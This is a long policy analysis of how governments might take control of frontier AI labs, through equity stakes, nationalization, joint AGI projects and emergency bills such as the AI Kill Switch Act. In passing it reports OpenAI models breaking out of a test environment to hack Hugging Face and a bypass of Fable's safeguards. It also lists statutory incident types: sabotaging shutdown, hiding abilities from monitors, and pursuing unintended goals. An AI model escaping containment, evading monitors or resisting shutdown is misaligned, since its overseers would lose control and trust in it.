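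Trump brought AI into this policy on June 5, when he told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials earlier, according to Lichtenberg, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, put the reported figure for OpenAI at 5%. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials had made no decision and that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest. A 5% stake, especially a nonvoting one, would give the public some of the profits but almost no say over what the company trains. A golden share with a veto over training runs or releases would be far more useful in an emergency, but a company would have to agree to it.

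Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, would go further. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would get half of each company, along with votes and seats on its board. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund's commissioners would have to promote public safety, worker welfare and fair competition, and the fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve existing shareholders' portions.

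Calling this a tax is presumably meant to avoid the duty to compensate. Shareholders would certainly argue that it was a taking, and they would have a decent case, because the government would end up holding the property itself. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and it went to committee the same day. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

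### Whether the state should own the labs

The best argument for full nationalization is that the alternatives leave the most important decisions with the company. Neither the DPA nor an order like June's would reliably stop a lab's internal research. A government that owned the labs could decide what they trained and could slow them down without worrying about competition among them. Congress made a similar choice about nuclear technology in 1946, when it gave the government ownership of nearly all fissionable material. Private companies could not own reactor fuel until 1964.

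Supporters of nationalization also object to private power itself. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes the companies' technology as a weapon of mass destruction and their business as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. He proposes sending the owners off with "$20 and bus fare", which would violate the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it might have been better for a government project to build human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

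The government could also nationalize the companies after a financial crash, as Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends. Low share prices would make compensation affordable. But investors would be unlikely to abandon companies that seemed months away from transforming the economy, so a crash would probably come when the government had less reason to act urgently.

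R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* condemns every form of state ownership, including minority stakes. The free-market think tank argues that state ownership replaces competition with political favoritism and teaches companies to please officials instead of customers. It notes that the Trump administration has already used its golden share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Because an AI company produces speech, similar pressure could affect the answers millions of people read. To address the economic and safety problems, the institute prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

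The argument about innovation matters less in an emergency, when the government may be trying to slow a technology down, and the argument about political abuse matters more. If the officials who fought Anthropic over its contract had owned the company, they could have removed its two restrictions on military use without a dispute or a judge's involvement. David Sacks warned in June that nationalization would speed up the merging of companies and government and could leave the US with a Chinese-style social credit system. A week later he defended the export order, so an opponent of state ownership may still accept state control.

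In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that governments will take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, and wants them to do it in ways that distribute some of the power. A statute authorizing a takeover could do this by giving Congress and an independent inspector access to the lab, and by ending the government's control on a set date unless Congress votes to extend it.

### How much of a takeover fits into months

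A president could take formal possession of a lab in a day, as Truman did with the steel mills. The president would probably lose it within about two months unless a statute authorized the seizure, in which case the government could keep the lab and settle compensation later. The government could acquire a minority stake in a few weeks if the company wanted the deal.

Running the lab is harder. The quickest method would be Sawyer's, which was to leave the existing managers in place and make them answer to the government. That would keep the systems running and give staff less reason to leave. But officials would depend on those managers to tell them what the models could do, and they could get much the same result by leaving the company private and placing inspectors in it.

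A deeper takeover would stall the lab's work. A top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year, and most foreign researchers could not get one. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would want to know who was paying. Until someone decided who could approve a training run, staff might stop the safety tests along with the research, while other labs in the US and China went on working. Even the threat of a takeover could do harm by giving a company a reason to finish a powerful model quickly or move it abroad.

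A court could undo Truman's seizure by ordering the mills returned. If a court returned an AI lab after eight weeks, the owners would get back the buildings, the chips and any employees who had stayed, but they could not easily check that the government had deleted its copy of the weights.

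## Proposals for a government-led joint AI project

Several writers and one official commission want, or at least expect, one or more governments to lead a joint project, meaning a single AI development program that would merge or replace private efforts. Most of them assume that the companies would more or less agree, so they say little about the legal means of taking control. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the mental work people can.

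### Who would belong and who would decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a frightened US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

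Five months later, the idea reached Congress as the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which recommended multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Production Act's more urgent rating, DX, for the supplies that AI needs. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that they had "sort of left" the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had AGI than China's.

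Other proposals would share control among countries. Many are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pay according to national income and have one vote each. In 2023 three researchers proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. The European Commission has also used the CERN comparison, but for a group of large computing centers that would serve companies and scientists without restricting private labs.

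*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research nonprofit Forethought, uses a different model, Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought also drafted a treaty.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025 meant as a prediction and not a recommendation, also includes a merger. In one of its two endings, the US government combines the country's leading AI projects to give more resources to OpenBrain, an invented company. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 20% to about 50%.

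| Proposal | Members | Control | Funding | What private labs may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | US labs and cloud companies, later allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea | US government | Congress, possibly trillions of dollars | Sell civilian products once the dangerous period is over |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | US companies under contract | Executive branch | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Everything they do now |
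| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that sign | Member states | Member states | Nothing at the frontier |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founding countries, then other countries and large companies | Votes in proportion to shares, 52% of them American | Members' investments | Train smaller models, compete for the project's contracts |
| *AI 2027* | One US company, with its rivals' computing power | Company leaders and US officials on a joint committee | Mostly the company | Very little, without their chips |

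Only Forethought's plan is detailed enough to test. According to its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the original Intelsat gave the US 60.1% of the votes but required another 12.5% for important decisions. Forethought's version would have nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the shares, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, 10% would go to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

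Whether the US could reach two-thirds by itself depends on how many shares carry votes. If all of them did, the nine founders together would have 67%, so the US would need votes from elsewhere if even one founder dissented. But companies can buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the US would hold 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, leaving the requirement for six founders as the only check on it.

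Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centers would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model until two-thirds of the founders agreed. An American government that decided to break the treaty would still have half the chips on its own soil and probably most of the researchers, so it could train a new model even if its partners withheld their parts of the old one. The safeguards would delay a breach by some months, which might give the partners enough time to respond.

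### One project or several

Supporters of a single project mostly want to end the race between companies. When five labs compete, none can safely slow down unless the others do, but a single project could decide to stop on its own. Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months each would be very valuable while AI is improving AI.

But an earlier Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), questions whether merging the labs would help as much as it seems. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulators could slow separate companies without merging them. Rivals also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. In the Fable affair in June, for example, the people who reported the way around Anthropic's safeguards worked for Amazon, which builds its own models.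 Staff inside a secret government project would have nowhere comparable to report a flaw, and nobody outside could look for one.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips would probably enlarge the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the dangerous moment. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that putting computing power under one organization would by itself bring the growth in the size of training runs forward by about a year. But China could respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And a government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically awkward to stop them halfway.

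Epoch's estimate also suggests a problem with using a joint project to buy time. If the window is only months long, a merger that speeds up training by a year could use up all of it unless the government held back the extra chips. Forethought's treaty plan accepts this speedup. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The theory is that an earlier AGI is worth having if the people building it can stop when they choose, but this depends entirely on their willingness to stop.

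*Situational Awareness* says the threat of theft is almost a sufficient reason for a government project, because no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. A single project could vet its staff, guard its buildings and draw on the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a far more attractive target. Forethought notes that attacks on it might be more serious and start earlier, and that a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. The Manhattan Project had the strictest security of its time, yet the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study that drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces operators and data center builders,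 concluded that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy.

Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that a single project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI, or the expertise to notice that someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. The public would have less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has little reason to sell its best work. Lawmakers could write in checks and balances, but the project could later ignore them, while companies that compete for customers are under constant pressure whatever their charters say.

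Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for more than two centuries. He finds it much more alarming that a chief executive might control superintelligence, and points out that the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a good argument against leaving the labs alone. But he adds in a footnote that an executive planning a coup would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. That reasoning applies equally to officials in a government project and to the officers whose refusal he relies on.

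Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from that cause below 10%, lower than many others do, and say that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% will care more about having a single project that can pause and less about who controls it. Forethought's 2026 plan tries to preserve the ability to pause while avoiding dictatorship by giving votes to other democracies. The plan is tentative, and its author still worries about concentrated power and slow, bureaucratic decisions.

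### Sabotage by rivals

Other governments might try to stop a joint project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states stop a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it or threatening to. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, argues in its AI Safety Newsletter that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can threaten its rivals' security, while one that loses control of it endangers everybody. In either case, rivals have a reason to stop the project early, for example with cyberattacks.

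*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposes an American crash program. The Week's *The artificial general intelligence dilemma* (2025) quotes its warning that such a program relies on rivals accepting "an enduring imbalance or omnicide" instead of acting to prevent it. Hendrycks added in a Lawfare interview that neither the United States nor China could count on a substantial lead over the other. By contrast, Germany and Japan didn't know enough about the original Manhattan Project to interfere with it.

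Critics of the theory doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Satellite images can reveal a missile silo but not how close a training run is to a dangerous result, so a rival would have to guess when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. That may be true, but governments would still not know when to act. If the uncertainty leads them to act early, an announced national project is in more danger than several private ones, because rivals would take the announcement itself as a signal.

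Keeping the labs private does not fully solve the problem either. The Cairo Review argues that the more American companies say their models could have catastrophic military uses, the more reason Beijing has to see them as already part of a national security project. Forethought's plan invites China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make that more likely. It also offers non-members that train no frontier models a share of the profits and a commitment not to use AI against their sovereignty. Whether Beijing would believe that commitment depends as much on how the treaty is drafted as on how the project is designed.

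### What the record says about speed

The Manhattan Project was slow to start. Albert Einstein's letter warning of an atomic bomb reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. After months of delay, the committee Roosevelt set up gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. Situational Awareness recounts that the committee then ignored British findings that a bomb was feasible, and that a full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. The Army created its Manhattan district in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took over that September. Within days he had the top priority rating for materials and an order to buy the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, and the first test took place in July 1945.

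Counting from the December 1941 decision, Roosevelt's officials needed 8 months to create an organization, about 16 to open its central laboratory and 43 to produce a bomb. They had a head start. University teams had been working on uranium for two years, a civilian research agency was already paying them, and the Army had engineers experienced in enormous construction jobs (Groves had been overseeing the Pentagon). Wartime laws also let officials sign contracts without competitive bidding.

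Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid vaccines, was much faster. Officials sketched it in April 2020, and President Trump announced it on May 15, with a former drug company executive and an Army general in charge. Final-stage trials of the first two vaccines began 73 days later. Regulators authorized one of them on December 11, 210 days after the announcement.

The program could move that fast because most of its parts already existed. The health department's office for buying emergency medicines dated from 2006 and had signed contracts with Johnson & Johnson and Moderna before the announcement. Moderna had injected its first volunteer in March with a vaccine whose design came from years of research on related viruses, and Congress had appropriated money the same month. The government also left the companies separate. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies and promised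 to buy doses before anyone knew which would work. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no federal money for development but received a $1.95 billion federal order.

A joint AI project in late 2026 would resemble Operation Warp Speed in some ways, because the companies, the science and many of the data centers already exist. But Warp Speed paid companies to do what they already wanted to, whereas in a joint AI project the government would ask them to give up their secrets, their independence and possibly their next model.

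Merging the labs would take time even if they agreed to it. Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, and their first major joint model, Gemini, came out almost eight months later, in December. Those researchers already had the same employer and didn't need security clearances to work together, so eight months looks optimistic for rival companies under a new government office. If Washington had only months to act, it could probably put several labs under contract to one office and give that office a say in their training runs, but a combined research team would come late, if at all.

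Including allies would slow the project further. Congress passed the law behind Intelsat in August 1962, and the founding countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. That was quick by diplomatic standards, and the US had to promise to renegotiate the terms later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, cut the US vote to a maximum of 40% and removed the American company that had been managing the satellite system from that role. CERN also took about two years, from a provisional council in 1952 to a convention in force in 1954.

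### What governments could agree in advance

Most of the delays were in writing rules, choosing sites, hiring and getting funding, not in the technical work itself. A government could do much of this preparation now, without first deciding whether it wants a joint project.

The charter is the part of a joint project that takes the least work. Forethought published its draft treaty in case an event suddenly makes leaders want an international project. The draft is a start, but Forethought calls it work in progress and has no current plans to develop it. A useful charter would at least name who can order a pause, who can release a model and when the arrangement ends. The commission's proposal for a race to AGI included none of these provisions.

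Allies' voting rights in a joint project need a firmer basis than an agreement between leaders. Aschenbrenner cites the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised to share atomic research and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. They kept the agreement secret, and few members of Congress knew of it. In 1946 Congress passed an atomic energy law that ended most of the sharing, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved this time and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, but allies would also want their voting rights written into a treaty or statute.

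Agencies can easily start clearances early. A top-secret clearance can take longer than the window itself, so an agency that waited would receive most of its cleared staff too late. Aschenbrenner's proposed core team of a few hundred people is small by the standards of the clearance system. Foreign researchers would be harder to clear, and officials would need a written policy on exceptions. Fermi is a precedent, since he was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in December 1942.

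Sites for a joint project are partly ready, since the Energy Department chose four of its own properties for AI data centers in July 2025, including Oak Ridge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends fast-track reviews for data center projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid, and points out that faster approval gives governments bargaining power over developers. A government could also use that power to ask developers for other commitments, such as handing over part of a data center in an emergency.

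The Pentagon already has contracts of this kind with airlines. Since the early 1950s, carriers have promised it aircraft for emergencies in return for a share of its peacetime business, and in August 2021 it called up 18 airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan. An AI version could pay labs and cloud companies a yearly fee for the right to call on a stated number of chips and engineers within days. This would avoid the court fight that a compulsory order would probably cause. The defense secretary could also quickly grant the DX rating that the commission wanted, without new legislation, as long as the Defense Production Act's temporary provisions remain in force past December. The rating would move a project to the front of American suppliers' queues but would not bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the chips.

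Official moves toward a joint project in 2026 have been limited. The closest thing to a federal AI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It aims to speed up scientific research with the department's supercomputers and data, and companies take part by agreement, so it merges no labs and puts no one in charge of frontier training. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions nationalization. The Cairo Review interprets this as a sign of contingency planning and expects the labs to become something like defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

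*AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 2026 report on a workshop they held in Ottawa with the Canadian government, recommends that governments other than the US and China lay the foundations for agreements that those two could join later. Forethought likewise suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the US government. Some of them would have leverage, since the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and South Korea makes much of the memory those chips use. They would have to settle their terms before a crisis, though, because withholding machines would take months to affect an AI lab that already has its chips.

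## The 2008 bank rescue and US bills drafted before a crisis

A government could write a charter for a joint project early, and someone could also draft the crisis law itself, as a bill that Congress could pass within days. Gabriel Sherman, who studies how people worried about AI could influence decisions in a crisis, argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the content of crisis laws is "determined almost entirely by proposals that were already written" and by existing relationships. One of his examples is the 2008 US bank rescue, which is a good test of this claim because the main documents are public.

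### Thirteen days in 2008

In late 2007, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson tried to get large banks to pool their money and buy troubled mortgage investments. According to Brookings (2018), the banks disagreed about pricing, the scheme looked too complex to carry out, and it never started. Paulson concluded that he could not handle a general crisis without legal authority and public money. In February 2008 he asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

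Two of Paulson's advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote the resulting memo, "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts that Paulson took them to discuss it with Fed chairman Ben Bernanke in April, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns failed. The memo's main plan was for the government to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The alternatives were to insure those assets, refinance the underlying home loans, or buy shares in the banks. Paulson did not send Congress a bill. Few members would have voted to spend so much before a disaster, and the request might have frightened investors.

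Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15. A run on money market funds then froze the market for short-term corporate borrowing, and Swagel (2009) recalls that this pushed the Treasury to ask Congress for $700 billion. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill on September 20. It would have let the Treasury secretary buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms he chose for two years, and section 8 would have barred every court and agency from reviewing his decisions.

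Treasury officials and congressional leaders bargained for about a week. On Monday, September 29, the House rejected the resulting bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. The Senate added tax breaks, raised the limit on deposit insurance, and passed the package on October 1. The House approved it on October 3, by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it that afternoon.

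Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would spend up to $250 billion of the money on shares in banks. On November 12 Paulson said the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) would not buy the troubled assets it was named for.

An example explains the change. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital to absorb losses, and it loses $4 billion. If the government buys $4 billion of its mortgage assets at the market price, the bank has swapped assets for cash and still has only $1 billion of capital. If the government buys $4 billion of new shares instead, the bank has $5 billion of capital again. Buying assets would have restored the bank's capital only if the Treasury had paid more than the market price.

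The switch was lawful because Congress had widened the definition of a troubled asset to include any financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, thought he needed to buy for financial stability. While the Treasury was still considering the switch, Baily and Litan (2008) pointed out that the act authorized the Treasury to buy securities that banks issued to raise capital. They thought this might restore confidence better than the asset purchases the act was known for.

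### What survived of the draft

Officials wrote the three-page bill in the days before they sent it, when the April memo was already months old. Sherman confuses the two documents in writing that the terms of the rescue followed a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

Congress kept the bill's $700 billion figure, the Treasury as buyer and an expiry date, which it moved up to the end of 2009 with a possible extension to October 2010. It removed section 8 and let courts overturn arbitrary decisions. It released the money in stages and kept a chance to block the last $350 billion. It also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and it limited executives' pay.

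The Treasury abandoned the rescue's central purpose less than six weeks after the law passed, but the policy that replaced it, buying shares, had been on the April memo's list. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Sherman's. Early writing supplied the options and the first proposal, but Congress decided how much control to keep over the Treasury, and events determined which option the Treasury used. Having a memo ready also did not amount to having a strategy. Six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), the watchdog it created, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

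Of his other two examples, the Patriot Act fits his claim well. It widened surveillance powers 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and drew on proposals that officials had earlier failed to get through Congress. The law on reporting cyberattacks that followed the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a software update, fits less well. A commission had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the hack became public in December 2020, but Congress did not pass the law until March 2022, and the agency in charge then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules. Having a draft ready did not shorten either delay enough to help when a government has only months to act.

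Sherman concedes that in all three cases the proposals came through relationships inside the government. Outside groups, his intended readers, may have much less influence. He also picked crises that ended in a law resembling an earlier draft, so his cases can't show how many drafts went unused.

### Bills and orders kept ready in the Cold War

During the Cold War, US officials planned for a crisis in which Congress might have only hours to act. From the 1950s on, emergency planners kept a draft bill, the Defense Resources Act, for the president to send to Congress at the start of a major war. It would have restored economic controls like those of the Second World War, including the power to take property and to set wages and prices. Congress never voted on it, and there is little public record of its successive versions.

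The surviving papers show some disagreement within the executive branch about standby powers. A Reagan Library document describes White House planners debating whether their policy statement could affirm the free market while allowing standby controls "under exceptional circumstances". They also disagreed about using the DPA to prepare industry. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote many of the drafts in those years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, an index of released records, lists Justice Department comments on a draft from 1985. In 1984 the attorney general objected that another FEMA draft gave the agency far too large a role. Justice Department lawyers seem to have been the most effective check on these documents, because hardly anyone else saw them.

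Presidential emergency action documents depend even less on Congress. They are orders, proclamations and messages that officials have kept ready for the president to sign since the Eisenhower administration. The government has never released one, but related records show that early versions covered censorship and the detention of people officials considered dangerous. The Brennan Center found, in papers from George W. Bush's presidential library, that his administration was revising at least one document based on section 706 of the Communications Act. A draft order that could cut off a data center may therefore already exist. If it does, an official in a sudden crisis would probably turn to it before anyone had written an order designed for AI.

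Signing an action document does not give the president new legal authority. A document that rested on an old statute or a claim of inherent power would face the same objections that defeated Truman's steel seizure and Trump's emergency tariffs. A standby bill would be slower, but it would give the president a new law passed for the crisis at hand, which is much safer in court than stretching the DPA.

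The main objection to both is secrecy. A special committee of the U.S. Senate (1976), which had counted about 470 emergency provisions in federal law, complained that Congress had "permitted the Executive branch to draft and in large measure to make the law". Members of Congress who first see a bill during an attack have little choice but to accept what the executive branch has drafted.

Drafts also have to be maintained. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* describes a loss of continuity in US mobilization planning, although the law still requires FEMA's administrator to advise the president on mobilizing industry and civilians. A 1988 White House order assigning emergency planning duties made the National Security Council the main forum for that planning. It also told the council to arrange contacts with Congress and the courts, which would make sense for AI drafts too.

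### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The AI bills are public, and their emergency clauses vary widely. The most sweeping are in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published in April 2024 as a model for members of Congress. The group's *Why America Needs AI Legislation* (2023) had called for "clear mechanisms to halt unsafe development". *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), goes through the bill clause by clause.

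The bill would create a new agency and sort AI systems into four tiers of concern. Developers of high-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model weights and deployment. A panel of three officials would decide on each application within 60 days.

Section 16 would let the president declare an emergency for up to a year if an AI-related risk to national security arises, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the act that the agency's head considers necessary against an imminent major security risk. Anyone who ignores an emergency order and fails to take steps within their power to comply would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years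 in prison.

Unlike the DPA, this draft would clearly let a president halt a training run, even for a model the company never meant to sell. But the trigger is broad, and in his account of section 16 Mowshowitz mentions no special procedure for challenging a declaration, so a company would have to sue in the ordinary way. An emergency needs no vote in Congress for the first year, so it could begin and end without needing approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

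Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need permission before they publish. Other critics attacked a clause under which judges were to amend any unconstitutional part to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution allows. Mowshowitz read it as a request to save as much of the bill as possible. Judges usually refuse to rewrite statutes, so the clause would probably have done little except make the bill easier to attack.

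Mowshowitz defended the emergency powers themselves by asking whether a president who decides that an AI system is an imminent threat should wait for Congress to pass a law. He dislikes states of emergency but thinks it is worse for a government to do the same thing under another name. The June export order partly supports his view, because the Commerce Department used a law about foreign buyers to take two models offline.

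The Center for AI Policy revised its proposal a year later. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits and keeps the emergency powers.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the word "nationalization"

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system unless these requirements were met, and a violator would pay at least $1 million a day.

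The bar on deployment is weaker than it looks because it requires only that a company take part in testing, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the bar does not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research. The duty to hand over information does cover such a model, and it is the bill's most useful part for officials trying to learn whether transformative AI is near.

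The bill mentions nationalization once. The program would "develop proposed options" for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for use if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The provision would require a study but would not give anyone the power to take over a company. If officials completed the study, they would have a takeover plan on file, much as the Treasury had its memo in April 2008.

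The bill has no emergency trigger, no power to halt training and no appeal procedure of its own. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up the program and 360 days to send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the recommendation would have been due on September 24, 2026, after the export order and OpenAI's models' break-in at Hugging Face. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

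Other legislators have already reused the text. Title VI of Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, a much larger bill that also covers children's online safety, has section headings that match this bill's main parts. Sherman's claim looks strongest in cases like this, because a staff member who needs a title on AI quickly will copy an existing one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The text has a print date of July 13, so the sponsors had a draft before the disclosure. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) called the bill one of the few bipartisan proposals in Congress on the risks of advanced models.

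The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. Within 90 days of passage, the Department of Homeland Security would require them to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident".

The emergency power begins when the homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determines that such an incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

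- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes any case where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

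The secretary could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would make the order easier to undo, and the secretary would have to verify compliance and report to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but in the spring that court took four weeks to answer Anthropic's request for a suspension.

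Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. That is about 15% of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, which might pay the fine for a few weeks if it thought it was close to a decisive advance. The attorney general could also ask a judge to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

The bill's triggers fit the two emergencies of 2026 badly. In June people had reported only a way around Fable's safeguards, not an incident of the kinds the bill lists, so the secretary could not have acted before harm occurred. In July harm did occur, but it began during a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a repeat of the OpenAI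 hack would apparently not trigger the power. The government could argue that such a hack is not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would rely on that phrase. Legislators could fix this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test.

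The bill also barely covers training. The shutdown actions it lists concern running a model or giving people access to it, and it covers only companies that offer the technology to others. A lab that used an alarming model only internally could argue that the bill did not apply. A shutdown order also could not recall a model whose weights are already public.

Finally, a shutdown order has no end date, so the secretary could keep a model offline indefinitely unless a court intervened. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft bill, by contrast, the president would need Congress's approval to continue past a year.

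| Draft | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy (2024) | AI-related risk to national security | President | Up to a year, then Congress | No special procedure described |
| Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | None for emergencies; testing applies above 10^26 operations | Energy secretary | Program ends after seven years | No special procedure |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | A covered incident that has already happened outside testing | Homeland security secretary | No limit | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

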